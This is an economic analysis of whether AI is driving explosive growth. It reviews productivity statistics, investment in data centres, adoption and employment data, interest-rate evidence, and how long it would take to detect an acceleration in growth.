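Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He extrapolated the rise in capital's share of income and found that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Capital's share outside farming, measured as all income that does not go to labour, has risen from 36.1% in early 2000 to 47.3% in the newest data, or about 0.42 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 2104, close to Nordhaus's estimate.

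A rising capital share is weak evidence by itself, since it could also come from rising housing costs or from problems in measuring income. Under his model, wages should be accelerating, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that real hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The tests are better at ruling out a slow build-up than a sudden acceleration. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth speeds up in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation is constant. If machines took over research, innovation would speed up, and a century-long extrapolation would be of little use.

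### Productivity in the newest figures

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and hours worked did not change.

A single quarter is weak evidence, partly because the figures are revised so much. The first estimates for that quarter were 3.4% for GDP growth and 3.6% for growth in output per hour. Other estimates have been revised down. BLS first estimated that output per hour grew 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but by late March the figure was 1.8%, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports. For the first quarter of 2026, BLS cut its estimate from 0.8% to 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). Over the year to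 the third quarter, output per hour grew 2.4%.

Annual figures are steadier, though the pandemic still distorts the early ones. Those below come from BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series.

| Year | Growth in output per hour | TFP growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.6% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

During the computer-led revival of 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by close to 3% a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 1.6%. The averages for 2023–25 are not far behind, at 2.5% and 1.3%, but including 2022 lowers them to 1.5% and 0.7%. The earlier revival also ended after about nine years, so even matching it would not show that a new growth mode had begun.

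Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year to the third quarter, compared with 2.4% overall. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts this sector at about 65% of the economy. If that were its weight in the total, productivity in the rest of business would have had to fall by more than 2% to produce the overall figure. A fall that large is hard to believe, so differences in how statisticians measure the two series probably explain part of the gap.

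Carollo and colleagues, who had finished most of their analysis by June 2026, think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that came before the spread of generative AI.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 million, but the imports are subtracted, so GDP rises by $40 million even if nobody ever uses the data centre. The same spending next year would add nothing to growth, because growth depends on the change in spending.

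Construction of this kind explains much of the recent strong growth. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the first estimate for the quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. Investment in software rose 9.6%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the later upward revision of GDP to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending.

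Imports offset part of this investment. Niu Zhanlin (2026), writing for the Chinese news service Cailianshe, reports that net exports took 3.2 percentage points off growth and that many of the chips and servers come from Asia. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres have also crowded out some home building.

Productivity gains from using AI should lower costs, while a construction boom tends to raise them. Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds no clear sign yet that AI is holding inflation down. Higher energy prices also raised inflation, so this is only modest evidence that the boom's effect on demand is larger for now.

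TFP growth is a better measure of the gains from using AI because it subtracts the contribution of extra equipment. TFP grew 0.8% in 2025, which is not a surge, but BLS has not yet published TFP for 2026, when AI agents became much more capable.

The signs are stronger in the information sector, where growth in output per hour has picked up sharply since generative AI arrived and has been well ahead of the national rate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Some of this growth may come from companies selling AI rather than using it, since AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. As with cotton spinning, the effect on national growth is limited because the sector is a small part of the economy.

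### Adoption, profits and jobs

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. But a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI agents. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

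In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies report some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey. This could mean that more companies are using AI without benefiting. The share does not measure the size of the effects, which could be growing at companies that already had them. Real gains also may not appear in profits, because competition may force firms to pass lower costs on to customers.

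Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). But they have a reason to sound optimistic, and AI's effects on productivity are not yet clear in national data.

Employment data suggest a larger change. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (2026) estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have on its pre-pandemic trend (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

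The report treats AI as a possible cause, but the decline began before AI agents could do much work alone. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 could also explain it. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the 1.5 million missing jobs are only about 1% of American employment. They are evidence of faster growth only if output keeps rising without those workers. Output did keep rising in the third quarter, while payrolls grew by only 63,000 a month, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*.

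AI Frontiers proposes watching whether AI spreads into regulated industries such as health care, and whether patents per dollar of research spending start to rise. These indicators would test the disputed assumptions in growth forecasts more directly. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics.

### Why time savings can disappear

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. They gave a randomly selected group an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. But the researchers found no change in the number or mix of tasks workers did, and workers used some of the saved time to work less outside normal hours.

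Workers benefit from finishing earlier, but GDP rises only if they produce more. If a quarter of all workers saved two hours of a 40-hour week and turned all of it into extra output, total output would rise by about 1.25%. Spread over five years, that is a quarter of a percentage point a year, too little to stand out in the table above. The gain could be even smaller if the next step is slow, such as getting a manager to approve each document.

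People's estimates of time saved can also be badly wrong. METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 programmers. With AI, the programmers took 19% longer, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. The result is weak evidence about the much better tools of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

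### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly counts things at the price people pay, so it can fall when a free chatbot replaces a paid tutor. Statisticians can also miss the benefit of being able to buy a new product at all, because it has no earlier price for comparison.

One way to estimate the missing value is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). On average, users wanted $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplying by 12 months and 82 million users gives about $97 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of US GDP. Such answers are hypothetical, and the value has probably grown since, but the total would have to grow tenfold to reach 3% of GDP.

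Nordhaus tested for hidden growth in another way, by looking at productivity in industries that use computers. If statisticians underestimate how much a company's computers have improved, the company will seem to get more output from the same inputs, and its industry will show fast growth in total factor productivity (TFP). He found no broad pattern of this kind up to 2014. The test does not work for free services that go straight to consumers, but the result makes a large hidden acceleration in business unlikely.

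### What interest rates imply

Bond markets could reveal an acceleration before it affects output. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this test in the essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Both effects push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. The standard formula is

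real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear that AI would kill everyone would also raise rates, because nobody would live to benefit from saving. Low long-term rates therefore count against both expectations. Share prices are harder to interpret, since fast growth raises future profits while higher interest rates reduce their value today.

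Chow and his co-authors compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with growth forecasts across countries and found that the two tend to rise together. Studies of longer periods give less support for this link. *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (James Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates. *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2021* (Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, 2022) found that real rates have drifted downward for centuries. The Industrial Revolution, the one well-documented change of growth mode, therefore did not come with a lasting rise in real rates.

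According to US Treasury figures, the real yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds was about 1.5% when the essay appeared in January 2023 and around 2.5% for much of 2025. Short-term real rates are lower. Mutikani reported that markets in December 2026 expected the Federal Reserve to raise its overnight rate to 4.00–4.25%, or about 0.3% after subtracting the latest inflation figure.

These rates are strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence against a small chance of it. A bond pays the same amount in every future, but the payment would matter little to someone who had become hundreds of times richer. Its price therefore mostly reflects the futures without a boom. The table applies the same formula to a 30-year bond, assuming that consumption growth either stays at 2% a year or rises to a continuous rate of 30% after ten years.

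| Chance of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 25% chance raises the rate by only about one percentage point, as much as real yields rose between early 2023 and 2025. That rise has other plausible explanations, including heavy government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's decision to hold fewer bonds. The Minneapolis Fed says data-centre investment pushes rates up, but weak housing investment offsets this for now.

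Rates could also stay low even if investors expected a boom. Workers who feared losing their jobs might save more, and ordinary savers might expect the gains to go to a few owners of AI. Caleb Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that concern about who will receive the gains would raise rates. If each household's share of future AI income depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, everyone will compete to save, and lenders will demand a high return on loans. In his main scenarios, one-year rates rise to 10–16%.

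Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. But the sample contains few releases, and other economic news also moves yields.

### How soon an acceleration would be visible

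*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many observations it takes to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. Its model covers AI research, in which improvements arrive at random times but, if progress is accelerating, at shorter and shorter average intervals. For an error rate of 5% in each direction, the number of improvements an observer must see is approximately

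n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. A smaller ℓ makes the acceleration harder to detect. If each improvement doubles the quality of AI software, and returns to research match the central estimates by Chan and colleagues, the observer needs about nine improvements. By then, only 9% of the expected time to the singularity remains. If each improvement is only 10%, the observer needs about 30, but roughly a third of the time is left.

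These results overstate how well a real observer could detect acceleration, because a real observer would not know the original pace or see every improvement. The model also supports Ord's point that a fixed generation time rules out a singularity.

A similar calculation works for annual growth figures. Suppose growth normally varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the variations are independent, and economists know the old trend exactly. The table shows how many years of data they would need for the same 5% error rates.

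| Change in trend growth | Years of data needed |
| --- | --- |
| Rises once by 0.5 points | 98 |
| Rises once by 1 point | 25 |
| Rises once by 3 points | 3 |
| Rises by 0.1 points every year | 19 |
| Rises by 0.5 points every year | 7 |
| Rises by 2 points every year | 3 |

By this standard, the recent improvement in American productivity cannot yet be distinguished from chance. Output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in 2007–19. Over a period of less than seven years, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, even if economists knew the old trend exactly.

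A modest growth effect could go unconfirmed for decades, while a jump to explosive growth would be obvious within a year or two. If growth started at 3% a year and followed a hyperbolic path to infinite output after 33 years, economists would need about 15 years of data to detect the acceleration. By then, growth would be 5.5% a year and infinite output would be 18 years away. Detection would probably take longer in practice, because booms last several years and statisticians keep revising their estimates.
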